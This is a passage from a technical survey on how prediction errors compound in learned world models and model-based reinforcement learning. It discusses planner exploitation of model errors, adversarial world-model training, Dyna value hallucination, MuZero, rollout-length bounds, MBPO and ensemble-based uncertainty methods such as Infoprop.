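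A video can have motion and look good but still be physically wrong. Guo and colleagues give an example from LongLive, where milk pours into a glass and the level rises, then falls while the milk is still flowing. They suggest this happens because the teacher model processes all the frames of a clip at once, so information about later frames can influence earlier ones, and because it evaluates only short pieces of a long video. In their own model's video, the level keeps rising.

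### How long do interactive worlds last?

In August 2025, Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, a world model that users can explore in real time, and gave its limit as a few minutes of continuous interaction. The longest of the text-to-video tests is similar, at 240 seconds. These durations measure how long a world remains visually consistent, not whether it responds correctly to a planner's actions.

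The tests in the table can't answer that question, because their videos are generated from text prompts, without actions. A game model that always showed a sharp, stable corridor would score well even if commands to turn left had no effect. A proper test would start from the same state, apply different actions, and compare each rollout with what really happens under those actions.

Xu and colleagues use a model that predicts the coming images and then derives the robot's actions from them. In their main method, extra modules learn to predict the next three chunks as well as the current one, because copying the last chunk works less well further ahead. This raised the success rate on simulated robot tasks from 75.6% to 85.8%. The success rate doesn't isolate the accuracy of the predicted images, because it also depends on the part of the model that chooses the actions, and real images keep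 correcting the history.

### Rollouts in a learned latent space

A model that only needs to support decisions may not have to generate images. The video models above work on compressed frames, which must keep enough detail to reconstruct the picture. A joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) does not have this requirement. Its encoder turns each observation into a vector, and its predictor learns to predict the vector of the next observation.

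*SkyJEPA* applies this to a quadrotor. One encoder summarises the last half second of measured states as a vector $s_t$, and another summarises the motor commands as $z_t$. The predictor then runs on its own output:

$$\tilde s_{t+1}=\mathrm{Pred}(s_t,z_t),\qquad \tilde s_{t+2}=\mathrm{Pred}(\tilde s_{t+1},z_{t+1}),\ \dots$$

Training uses a multi-step loss over 20 steps (one second), which compares each $\tilde s_{t+k}$ with the encoder's vector for the real measurements at that time. With this loss alone, the encoder could make prediction perfect but useless by giving every situation the same vector. A second term therefore pushes the vectors toward a bell-curve distribution in every direction.

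The paper's main argument for lower drift is that a model that reconstructs every measurement must also reproduce sensor noise and other irrelevant detail. A latent vector can omit this detail, so the model has less to get wrong and feed into later predictions. The argument should be stronger for camera images, where most pixels may be irrelevant to the task.

*SkyJEPA* contrasts this with autoregressive prediction, but its predictor is autoregressive too. The equation above has the same form as any other rollout, so the bounds on error growth still apply, with distances measured between latent vectors. A latent space helps only if the predictor makes smaller errors there or magnifies them less. The 20-step training and the half-second history could also reduce drift, so a comparison with an ordinary one-step model wouldn't show how much the latent space contributes.

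A controller needs positions and speeds, but the predictor outputs abstract vectors. After training the predictor, the team freezes it and trains another network to convert each vector into small corrections to the quadrotor's acceleration and rotation. Standard equations of motion then turn these into a path. The computed position never goes back into the predictor, so a position error can't disturb the latent rollout, but it can still grow. A constant acceleration error of 0.1 metres per second squared puts the position off by 5 centimetres after one second and by 20 after two, even if the latent error doesn't grow.

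To find out how much damage the feedback does, *SkyJEPA* compares the error of a rollout with the error under teacher forcing, when the model receives the true past at every step:

$$\text{compounding ratio at step }k=\frac{\text{error of the rollout at step }k}{\text{teacher-forced error at step }k}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that running on its own predictions does not increase the model's error. The ratio also has no units. This is useful for latent models, because doubling the length of every vector would double both errors without changing the quality of the predictions.

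A low ratio of rollout error to teacher-forced error doesn't guarantee a good forecast. A model whose error grows from 0.01 under teacher forcing to 0.10 in a rollout has a ratio of 10. A model whose error grows from 0.20 to 0.30 has a ratio of only 1.5, but its rollout error is three times as large. The ratio has to be read together with the error in physical units.

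## What does drift do to planning?

A rollout's error in physical units measures the forecast's accuracy, but a planner only has to rank plans well enough to pick a good one. If a model underestimates the cart's speed by the same amount for every push, the planner may still choose the right push. Conversely, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that strikingly realistic video can be unreliable for control if the model loses track of hidden state or of what actions do.

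### One overrated plan among a thousand

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans whose true rewards lie between 0 and 10, and the best is worth 10. The model predicts 999 of them exactly but predicts 12 for a plan worth 2. The planner chooses that plan and earns 2, even though the model's average error is only 0.01. A second model underestimates every plan by 5, so its average error is 500 times as large, but a planner using it earns 10 because the best plan still ranks first.

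A test on 50 randomly chosen plans would include the overrated plan only 5% of the time, but the planner finds it every time because it searches for the highest prediction. This is called model exploitation. Underestimates do less harm. If the model had predicted 0 for the plan worth 2, the planner would still have chosen the best plan.

Small errors are enough to mislead a planner that compares many plans. Suppose every plan has a true reward of 10 and the predictions are normally distributed around 10 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 10 predictions is about 11.5 on average, and the highest of 1,000 is about 13.2. The planner loses nothing because all the plans are equally good. But if the true rewards vary as much as the errors do, the plan chosen from 1,000 is on average about 1 point worse than the best one.

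Drift tends to make prediction errors larger for long plans and for plans that lead away from the recorded data, so those plans are the most likely to reach the top of the ranking by mistake.

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named the underlying problem. Developers fit the model to make the recorded transitions probable, then use it to maximise a reward that wasn't used in the fitting. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues, cites recent research showing that a model's accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the actions chosen with it.

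Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, point out that an accurate model can still fail if the agent seeks out the few states where it is wrong, and an inaccurate model can still be useful if the agent's actions never expose its errors. They propose training the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the expected reward, so that improving either one raises the bound. Their practical algorithm, which is only loosely based on this objective, performed about as well as earlier model-based methods, and better on some tasks where exploration is difficult.

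*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes the mismatch as often acceptable when an agent has a single task, because the model can specialise in the states the agent's current policy visits. The mismatch becomes critical when the environment changes.

### What replanning can and can't repair

Model predictive control limits the effect of drift because it executes only the start of each plan. Under the error bound from the earlier example, with $L=1.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the first prediction is off by at most 0.01 and the twentieth by at most 0.57. A controller that replans after every push will have observed the real cart nineteen times before the twentieth push, so it never has to rely on the twentieth prediction to know where the cart is.

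The late predictions still influence the first action, though. If the model predicts a large false reward at step 20, the controller starts moving towards it now. Replanning can't undo that action, which matters if it tips over a glass or puts a helicopter into a dive.

Replanning corrects the planner's starting state but not the model. Suppose a model predicts that a robot can drive through a thin wall to a goal on the other side. The robot drives up to the wall and stops, and the camera shows that it is still on the near side. The next plan starts from the correct position but goes through the wall again. Unless someone refits the model to the failed attempts, the robot may keep pushing against the wall indefinitely.

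### Gradient planning exploits the model more than sampling does

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of exploitation. Its main world model, DINO-WM, predicts the features that a fixed image encoder extracts from camera images. The user supplies an image of the goal, and the planner looks for actions that bring the predicted features close to the goal image's features.

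Let $\hat z_{H+1}$ be the predicted features after $H$ actions, $z'_{H+1}$ the features of the image that the simulator produces after the same actions, and $z_{\text{goal}}$ those of the goal. The gap is

$$\Delta=\underbrace{\|z'_{H+1}-z_{\text{goal}}\|^2}_{\text{simulated distance}}-\underbrace{\|\hat z_{H+1}-z_{\text{goal}}\|^2}_{\text{planned distance}}.$$

A large positive gap means that the plan looks much better in the model than it turns out to be.

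Agrawal and colleagues compared a gradient planner with the cross-entropy method. The gradient planner starts from one random action sequence and adjusts it 100 times. The cross-entropy method draws 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds and refits its distribution to the best 30 each time. They measured the gap between planned and simulated distance on 50 held-out trajectories in PointMaze, where a ball has to reach a goal in a maze. The gap grew as the gradient planner adjusted its actions, because the planned distance shrank but the simulated distance did not. The cross-entropy method had practically no gap.

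The amount of search can't explain this difference. In the example with 1,000 plans, comparing more plans made the overestimate worse, but here the cross-entropy method evaluated 9,000 rollouts and the gradient planner only 100, so how a planner searches evidently matters too.

Agrawal and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that gradient descent, by smoothly changing the actions to reduce the planned distance, reaches features that the training data never covered. The other is that the planned distance, as a function of the actions, has many poor local minima and flat regions. Training makes the predictions accurate but doesn't constrain their slopes. For example, a model error of $0.01\sin(1000a)$ for an action $a$ is never larger than 0.01, but it changes the slope by up to 10. A gradient planner follows the slope, whereas a sampling planner uses only the predicted values. The cross-entropy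 method also averages its best 30 sequences, so a single sequence that lands in a narrow region the model overrates has little influence on the next round.

### Two ways of retraining the model

Online World Modeling, the first remedy that Agrawal and colleagues tried, applies the idea of DAgger to the planner's own trajectories. The gradient planner receives the start and end of a recorded trajectory and plans a route between them. The simulator executes the planned actions, the encoder turns the resulting images into features, and the model trains on these corrected trajectories. The targets are correct because they show the actual results of the planned actions, but the method requires a simulator.

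Adversarial World Modeling needs only the recordings. It searches for small changes to the features and the action that increase the model's error the most, then trains the model to predict the recorded next features anyway:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbf E\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\delta_a}\big\|f_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\;a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\big\|^2\Big].$$

The changes to the features, $\delta_z$, and to the actions, $\delta_a$, must stay within fixed limits. The method approximates the worst change with a single gradient step, which doubles the number of backward passes in training. It again uses the time-aligned target, which has the same flaw because a slightly different action would really lead to a slightly different state. The changes therefore have to be small. In the Wall task, large changes to the features could significantly reduce the success rate.

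The table gives the planner's success rate over 50 trials, as a percentage. In PushT, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. In Wall, an agent passes through a door into another room. In Reacher, a two-joint arm moves to a target. Online World Modeling wasn't tested on Reacher.

| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, online | Gradient, adversarial | Cross-entropy, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
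| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |

All the planners executed one action of a five-action plan before planning again. With the original model, the gradient planner still failed in 20% to 58% of trials. The rollouts were only five predictions long, so a planner can find a model's mistakes without a long, badly drifted rollout.

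Adversarial training also helped the gradient planner on two tasks scored by how closely the final shape matched the goal. Its score rose from 17.7 to 39.5 for pushing a rope, the same as the cross-entropy method's, and from 74.1 to 78.7 for pushing a pile of particles, where the cross-entropy method scored 80.3. The gradient planner needed about a tenth of the cross-entropy method's computing time. Adversarial training also improved a different world model, LeWM, from 72% to 82% on PushT and from 74% to 80% on Wall.

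The most difficult test used recordings of people moving, where each action is 48 numbers describing the change in body pose. At the longest horizon, the cross-entropy method did worse than gradient planning with either version of the model. It drew only 128 sequences per round, which is few for such a large action space.

### Is missing data the cause?

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that poor data coverage is not necessarily the cause of the gap, and that more data and computation alone won't make gradient planning viable. Their results count against the simplest form of the coverage explanation, because training the model on trajectories its own planner had produced, with outcomes from a perfect simulator, didn't change success on PushT and Wall.

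The evidence is too weak to support the stronger conclusion. With 50 trials, a success rate of 76% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. If the trials were independent, two equal scores would still be compatible with a true improvement of 10 points or more. Online World Modeling also used fewer trajectories than adversarial training on PushT (6,000 against 20,000) and PointMaze (500 against 2,000). On Wall, both methods used the same number of trajectories, but adversarial training went through them twice.

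The measurements of the gap are also hard to reconcile with the success rates. Agrawal and colleagues report that Online World Modeling failed to reduce the gap, but they measured the gap only in PointMaze, the one task where the method raised success (from 68% to 88%). Either the gap is a poor guide to success when the controller replans, or something other than the gap improved. The evidence that adversarial training smooths the planning problem comes from PushT, where Agrawal and colleagues plotted the planned distance over a two-dimensional slice of the possible action sequences. The plot became smoother after adversarial training but hardly changed after Online World Modeling.

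Online World Modeling addresses planner-induced shift, but it covers only real states. The model also has to predict from its own predicted features, which may not match any real image. Adversarial training alters the features directly, so it probably covers some of these inputs. Its success could therefore come from smoother slopes, from this extra coverage, or from both. Training the same model on its own predicted features, the approach used in Data as Demonstrator, would help separate these explanations.

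### What Ross and Bagnell's guarantee requires

Ross and Bagnell proved that collecting data with the planner's own policy works under certain conditions, so it's worth asking why it didn't work on PushT and Wall. Their result is clearest when set beside their bound, described earlier in words, for a model fitted once to a fixed set of data. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy, $\hat\pi$ the policy computed from the model, and $\pi'$ any policy to compare it with. Then

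$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi')+\text{planner error}+\frac{c_{\hat\pi}+c_{\pi'}}{2}\,H\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the model's average error on the training data and each $c$ is the mismatch factor for the policy in its subscript. The scale $H$ equals $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the range of the costs.

For their loop, which alternates between collecting data and refitting the model, the last term becomes $c_{\pi'}H$ times the error of the best model in the class, plus a regret that shrinks with the number of rounds. The term no longer contains $c_{\hat\pi}$, which nobody can know in advance. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, so $H=9{,}900$ and no policy's total cost can exceed 100. If $c_{\pi'}=2$ and the new policy visits some pair 1,000 times as often as it appears in the data, the bound for the fixed data is about 4,960, which is useless because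 it exceeds the maximum possible cost. With the same model error and negligible regret, the bound for the loop is 19.8.

The guarantee depends on the exploration half of the data. Without it, the model could fit the states the current policy visits but be inaccurate on the exploration states, and the loop could settle on a mediocre policy. In simulated helicopter tests, an earlier procedure by Abbeel and Ng, which used expert flights only in the first round, improved at first and then stopped improving. For hovering, Ross and Bagnell's loop performed well with all three exploration sources they tried, while fitting a model to a fixed source worked with only one. The loop also eventually outperformed the expert controller, because it learned a better linear model of the states that the noise pushed the helicopter into.

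The guarantee is that either one of the policies is good or no model in the class has a low error on the collected data. It doesn't reduce the planner's error, so a gradient planner can still get stuck in a poor local minimum. Online World Modeling's algorithm, as listed, trains only on the planner's trajectories, without the equal share of exploration data. The theorem, like the coupling bound, also treats any deterministic prediction that isn't exactly right as completely wrong. The results on PushT and Wall therefore don't contradict the theorem.

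### Values for states that can't occur

A Dyna agent plans in the background, using simulated steps to update its estimates of how much each action is worth. From a state $s$ and action $a$, the model predicts a reward $\hat r$ and a next state $\hat s'$, and the agent moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$\hat r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(\hat s',a').$$

If $\hat s'$ can't occur, the agent has never corrected that state's value from experience. The value depends on the initial estimates and how they generalise, and the maximum selects whichever action happens to have the highest estimate.

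Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, call these hallucinated values. They built a grid called Borderworld to isolate the problem. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the centre, and unreachable cells border the grid. They gave the agent a model that was perfect except that it allowed steps into the border, and they set all initial values to 1.

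Suppose $\gamma=0.95$ and the agent stands beside the border, twenty steps from the goal. Walking to the goal is worth about 0.38, but under the model a step into the border appears to be worth 0.95. When the agent tries that step, it stays where it is and lowers its estimate of the step's value. The next simulated step raises the estimate again, and real experience can't correct the value of the border cell itself because the agent can't enter it.

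One solution is to run the model backwards. From a real state, the model predicts an earlier state and action that could have led there. The agent then updates the earlier state's value using the simulated rewards and the real state's value. If the predicted state is impossible, the error mostly affects the value of a state that the agent will never visit. The model can predict several steps back, but each update still uses the value of the real state at the end of the simulated sequence.

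In Borderworld, all three methods that update the values of real states towards those of simulated states stopped improving early, while backward methods that avoid such updates kept earning rewards. Aminmansour and colleagues then used models learned from 100,000 recorded steps in three standard tasks. In Catcher and Puddleworld, those three methods did worse than Q-learning, which uses the same updates without a model, so planning this way with the learned model was worse than not planning. In the cart-and-pole task, two of the three did better than Q-learning. The multi-step backward method performed best overall.

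Updating the models while the agents learned didn't remove the pattern. When a hallucinated value is too high, the agent visits the region and collects data that may correct the model, but when the value is too low, the agent avoids the region and doesn't collect that data.

The standard tasks provide less direct evidence than Borderworld. A backward method that took only one simulated step also avoided hallucinated values, but it did worse than Q-learning in Puddleworld, probably because it spread information about rewards too slowly. The multi-step method's advantage could therefore come partly from spreading that information faster. Another problem, specific to backward models, is that several states may lead to the same next state, and which of them is most likely depends on the policy that collected the data. Aminmansour and colleagues avoided part of this problem by collecting the initial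 data with a fixed policy.

### Rejecting impossible targets

An agent can also keep a forward model and discard its impossible predictions. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) train a separate evaluator to estimate how many steps the agent needs to reach a target, their term for a proposed state, whether a predicted next state or a distant subgoal.

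After each real step from $s$ to $s'$, the evaluator updates its estimate for a target $g$:

$$D(s,g)\leftarrow 1+D(s',g).$$

The distance is 0 if $s'$ matches the target and infinite if the episode ends without reaching it. For an impossible target, nothing sets the distance to 0, so each update pushes the estimate higher. The evaluator predicts a probability for each number of steps, not just an average. An agent that simulates one step at a time can therefore reject a predicted next state if the evaluator assigns a low probability to it being one step away.

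A target can be impossible to reach from every state or only from the current one. In one game, the agent must collect a sword and a shield before it fights a monster, and it can't drop either item. A target image that doesn't include the agent is always impossible to reach. A target image that shows the agent without a sword is possible at the start, but not after the agent has picked up the sword.

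An evaluator trained only on states the agent has reached never learns to recognize impossible targets. A quarter of the evaluator's training targets therefore come from the generator, the model that proposes targets. Another quarter come from other episodes, which helps the evaluator recognize states that are real but no longer reachable, and the remaining half come from the same episode.

In the sword-and-shield game, about 3% of the generated targets were never possible and about 5% were impossible from the current state. If each of five subgoals independently has this combined 8% chance of being impossible, 34% of plans contain at least one impossible subgoal. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with Skipper and LEAP, two agents that plan through subgoals, the evaluator reduced the share of plans that relied on impossible targets and improved performance on new layouts. It also significantly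 improved a Dyna agent, which skipped the updates that the evaluator rejected.

The evaluator is learned too, so a planner that searches widely enough may find impossible targets that the evaluator accepts. The evaluator also needs a rule for deciding whether the agent has reached a target. This is easy in the small grid worlds of these experiments but harder with camera images or continuous measurements, where two states are almost never identical. Even when the evaluator accepts a target, the predicted reward for reaching it can be wrong.

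### Models that predict only rewards and values

Every method so far asks the model to predict states. If the planner only uses rewards and values, a model could leave out everything else. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a model with limited capacity should spend it this way. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, the Bellman update is

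$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s)=\mathbf E\big[r+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same updates for all of them.

For example, suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and these are worth 4 and 6. A model that always predicts state C, worth 5, gives the same value update as the true dynamics, provided the rewards also agree. A planner that uses these values plans just as well with this model, even though the predicted state is always wrong.

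The equivalence holds only for the chosen policies and functions. Under another policy, A, B and C might be worth 2, 10 and 5. The correct average is then 6, but the model still gives 5. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) states this dependence in its definition. Adding policies and functions makes the model useful for more plans, but each addition is another condition the model has to meet.

MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is the best-known model of this kind. One reason for its design, according to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), is that modelling errors may compound during planning if developers train the model separately from the planner. MuZero turns an observation into a hidden state, then updates that state for each action in a recorded sequence. Training compares the predicted reward, value and policy with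 their targets at every step. The hidden states have no targets, so they can leave out anything that doesn't affect these predictions.

Training the model to predict images as well seems to add little. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that training MuZero to reconstruct observations made the model slightly more accurate but didn't change its behaviour in any important way.

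The main objection is that a planner can exploit a model trained on values too. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's model generally can't evaluate policies accurately, especially those that differ more from the policy that collected the data, so planning from scratch with the model didn't work well. A value-equivalent model doesn't need to predict irrelevant details, but it is still subject to planner-induced shift. It is also tied to the rewards it was trained on, whereas a DINO-WM user can supply a new goal image at any time.

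MuZero plays well despite these errors partly because its search relies on a policy prior, a network's estimate of which actions are promising. The prior was already known to speed up the search. *What model does MuZero learn?* found that it also keeps the search in regions where the model is more accurate, so less error accumulates in the plans. However, this limits how much the search can improve on the policy.

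## How long should a simulated rollout be?

MuZero's policy prior limits drift indirectly. A more direct way to limit it is to stop the simulation early and estimate the remaining rewards with a learned value function. But the value function has errors too, so shortening a rollout replaces some model error with value error.

### Where each error enters

Suppose a rollout starts from a real state $s_t$ and runs for $k$ steps. Its estimate of the value is

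$$\hat V_k(s_t)=\underbrace{\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{t+j}}_{\text{rewards predicted by the model}}+\underbrace{\gamma^k\,\hat V(\hat s_{t+k})}_{\text{learned value of the last state}}.$$

With $k=0$, the estimate comes entirely from the value function. As $k$ grows, the discount $\gamma^k$ reduces the value function's share, but the rewards come from states that have drifted further from the true trajectory. Drift also affects the value term, because its input is a predicted state.

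Let $e_j$ be the drift after $j$ steps, $K_R$ and $K_V$ the Lipschitz constants of the reward and the true value, and $\delta$ the largest error of the learned value function. If the reward function is exact and the model and the system receive the same actions, then

$$\text{error}\le\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^jK_R\,e_j+\gamma^k\,(K_V\,e_k+\delta).$$

Suppose drift follows the recursion from the discussion of error growth, with amplification $L$ and fresh error $\varepsilon$, and that $\gamma L<1$, so that $K_V=K_R/(1-\gamma L)$. Adding one more step to the rollout then raises the bound by $\gamma^{k+1}K_V\varepsilon$ and lowers it by $\gamma^k(1-\gamma)\delta$. The extra step is worthwhile if

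$$\gamma K_V\,\varepsilon<(1-\gamma)\,\delta.$$

For example, with $\gamma=0.9$, $K_R=1$, $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the constant $K_V$ is 10, and an extra step helps if the value function can be off by more than 0.9.

The condition doesn't contain $k$, so if the fresh error is the same at every step, the bound favours either no rollout or an endless one. An intermediate length is best only when the fresh error grows along the rollout, as it does when the inputs become less familiar to the model. For example, if the fresh error starts at 0.01 and doubles every five steps, and $\delta$ is 3.6, the rollout should stop after about ten steps. This suggests stopping each rollout when the model becomes unreliable, which may happen at a different step each time.

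When $\gamma L$ exceeds 1, drift grows faster than discounting shrinks it, and this calculation no longer applies. In the corresponding case for graph world models, Song and Cai derive a bound on planning loss that grows faster than linearly with the horizon.

### A less accurate model favours a shorter planning horizon

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studied a related way to shorten the horizon, which is to lower the discount factor. A planner with discount factor $\gamma$ looks roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, so $\gamma=0.99$ corresponds to 100 steps and $\gamma=0.9$ to 10.

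The task has a true discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, which the planner may replace with a smaller $\gamma$. The planner estimates the transition probabilities from $n$ samples of each of the $|S||A|$ state-action pairs and then computes the best policy for this estimated model. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then with probability at least $1-p$ the loss in value is at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}}_{\text{cost of neglecting later rewards}}+\underbrace{\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{p}}}_{\text{cost of planning with an estimated model}},$$

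where $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal for some transition probabilities, given the known rewards.

With $\gamma_{\text{eval}}=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$, lowering $\gamma$ to 0.9 raises the loss from neglecting later rewards from 0 to 90, but reduces the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ from 10,000 to 100. More data reduces only the loss from using an estimated model, so the best horizon gets longer. If $|\Pi_\gamma|$ stays at its maximum, the horizon that minimizes the bound is proportional to $\sqrt n$, so four times as much data doubles it, up to the true horizon.

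Jiang and colleagues explain this as a form of overfitting. At $\gamma=0$, only the policy that maximizes immediate reward can be optimal, barring ties. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies become candidates, and the planner is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the estimated model. With 10 states and 2 actions, the number of candidates grows from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

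The pattern also held in 1,000 randomly generated environments of this size, using 5 to 50 recordings of ten random steps each. The best planning discount could be lower than the true value of 0.99, and it tended to rise with the amount of data.

This result supports short horizons, but for a somewhat different reason than drift. The estimated model is a frequency table over a few known states, so its rollouts never produce an impossible state. The shortened planner also neglects later rewards, whereas a short rollout that ends with a value function still counts them.

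### Short rollouts from real states

The best-known method built on short rollouts is model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, designed as a form of Dyna. It works as follows:

1. Fit an ensemble of seven networks to all the real transitions collected so far.
2. Take one step in the real environment with the current policy and store it.
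3. Draw 400 stored real states at random, and roll out the current policy from each for $k$ steps in the model.
4. Update the policy and the value function 20 to 40 times on the simulated transitions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, refitting the ensemble at regular intervals.

Janner and colleagues call these branched rollouts because each branches from a real trajectory. Their tasks last 1,000 steps, so a simulation that started at the beginning would have to run for hundreds of steps to reach the later states. A branched rollout can start at any real state the agent has visited and run for only a few steps. For step 4, MBPO uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that learns a policy and a value function from stored transitions.

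#### Why the worst-case bound recommends no model

The analysis imagines running the old policy in the real environment up to the branching point, and then the new policy in the model for $k$ steps. Let $\epsilon_m$ bound the model's average total variation error on states the old policy visits, and let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. The new policy's true return is then at least its return under the branched scheme minus

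$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_\pi+2\epsilon_\pi+k\,(\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi)\right].$$

A short rollout has a drawback here too, because most of the trajectory uses an outdated policy. The drawback doesn't come from a value function, since the bound doesn't contain one.

Going from $k$ to $k+1$ steps reduces the bracketed expression by $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$, because the rollout relies less on the old policy. It also adds $\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi$ in model error, which is at least twice the reduction even if the model is perfect on the old policy's states. The penalty is therefore always smallest at $k=0$, when the agent doesn't use the model at all.

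The bound is so pessimistic because it assumes nothing about how well the model generalises. It treats the model's prediction as completely wrong whenever the new policy acts differently from the old one.

Janner and colleagues trained a model on the states visited by one policy, kept improving the policy without retraining the model, and tested the model on the states visited by each later policy. The model's error grew as the policy changed, but more slowly when the model had more training data.

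If one replaces $\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi$ with $\epsilon_{m'}$, the model's error on the new policy's states, and removes the constant that the old estimate required, an extra step pays as long as

$$\epsilon_{m'}<\gamma^k\,\epsilon_\pi.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the best length is 11 steps if the model's error is 90% of the policy change, and 69 steps if it is 50%. When the error exceeds the policy change, the best length is again zero. The formula shows that a rollout can be worthwhile, but Janner and colleagues didn't use it to compute their rollout lengths.

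#### What MBPO achieved in 2019

On simulated robots, MBPO learned much faster than SAC alone and reached similar final performance. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. Running SAC without a model, but with as many updates per real step as MBPO, sped up its learning only slightly.

On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. Keeping them at 1 step retained much of the benefit. According to Janner and colleagues, the model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these produced worse policies than shorter ones. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

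They also checked for model exploitation. On Hopper, a trained policy's returns in the model correlated closely with its real returns, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. The agents in these experiments kept collecting real data, so they would soon have tried any action the model overrated and added the outcome to the training set.

### Measuring uncertainty with an ensemble

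A fixed rollout length applies to every starting state, although the model may be reliable around some and poor around others. An ensemble of networks provides an estimate of where the model is poor. Each network starts from different random weights and often trains on a different random resample of the data. The networks learn nearly the same function in regions the data covers well, but extrapolate differently elsewhere.

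Each of the $E$ networks predicts a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. For a single state variable, the variance of a prediction from a randomly chosen network is

$$\underbrace{\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sigma_e^2}_{\text{noise in the system}}+\underbrace{\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement between networks}},$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. Noise in the system, called aleatoric uncertainty, remains however much data the modeller collects. Disagreement indicates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data.

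The networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction. In Talvitie's Mini-Golf, the model's pixel neighbourhood is too small to show an approaching bounce, so every network would lack the same information. Low disagreement is therefore better evidence that the data are sufficient than that the model class is adequate.

STEVE, which Buckman and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses such estimates to combine value targets from rollouts of different lengths, giving more weight to the less uncertain targets. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) learns to estimate how much model error accumulates around each state, much as an agent learns values, and uses the estimate to choose the planning horizon.

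MACURA, the method in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), stops a rollout when it leaves the region where the model is sufficiently accurate. Its theorem guarantees that a policy improves in the real environment if it improves by more than a certain margin in the model. The margin depends on the largest model error inside that region, so errors in places the rollouts never reach no longer affect it.

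### Infoprop removes some uncertainty and counts the rest

MACURA tests each step separately, so a long series of moderately uncertain steps can pass every test. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Infoprop, which also keeps a running total of the uncertainty.

The usual way of rolling out an ensemble, used in MBPO, is to pick a network at random for every step. This method is flawed because disagreement between the networks becomes extra randomness in the simulation. Suppose a random walk has real noise with a variance of 1 per step, and disagreement adds another 1. After 100 steps, the simulated positions have a variance of 200, twice the true value, even if the ensemble's average prediction is exactly right.

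Infoprop first combines the networks into one estimate of the real dynamics, giving more weight to networks that predict less noise. Let $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\Sigma$ be the mean and variance of this estimate, and $\Sigma^\Delta$ the variance due to disagreement. It then samples a next state $\hat s$ from a random network, as MBPO does, but treats it as a noisy measurement of where the real system would be. A Kalman update, the standard formula for combining an estimate with a noisy measurement, gives

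$$K=\frac{\bar\Sigma}{\bar\Sigma+\Sigma^\Delta},\qquad \text{mean}=\bar\mu+K(\hat s-\bar\mu),\qquad \text{variance}=(1-K)\,\bar\Sigma,$$

and the rollout continues from a state drawn from this distribution.

If both variances are 1 and the sampled state lies 2 above the mean, the corrected distribution is centred 1 above the mean, with a variance of 0.5. Over all possible samples, the corrected states have variance $\bar\Sigma$, so the disagreement no longer increases the spread of the simulated states.

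Drawing directly from the combined estimate would give the same spread. The advantage of the indirect method is that the remaining variance, here 0.5, measures how uncertain the corresponding real state still is once the sampled state is known. Infoprop expresses this uncertainty as an entropy in bits and sums it along the rollout.

#### Two limits on a rollout

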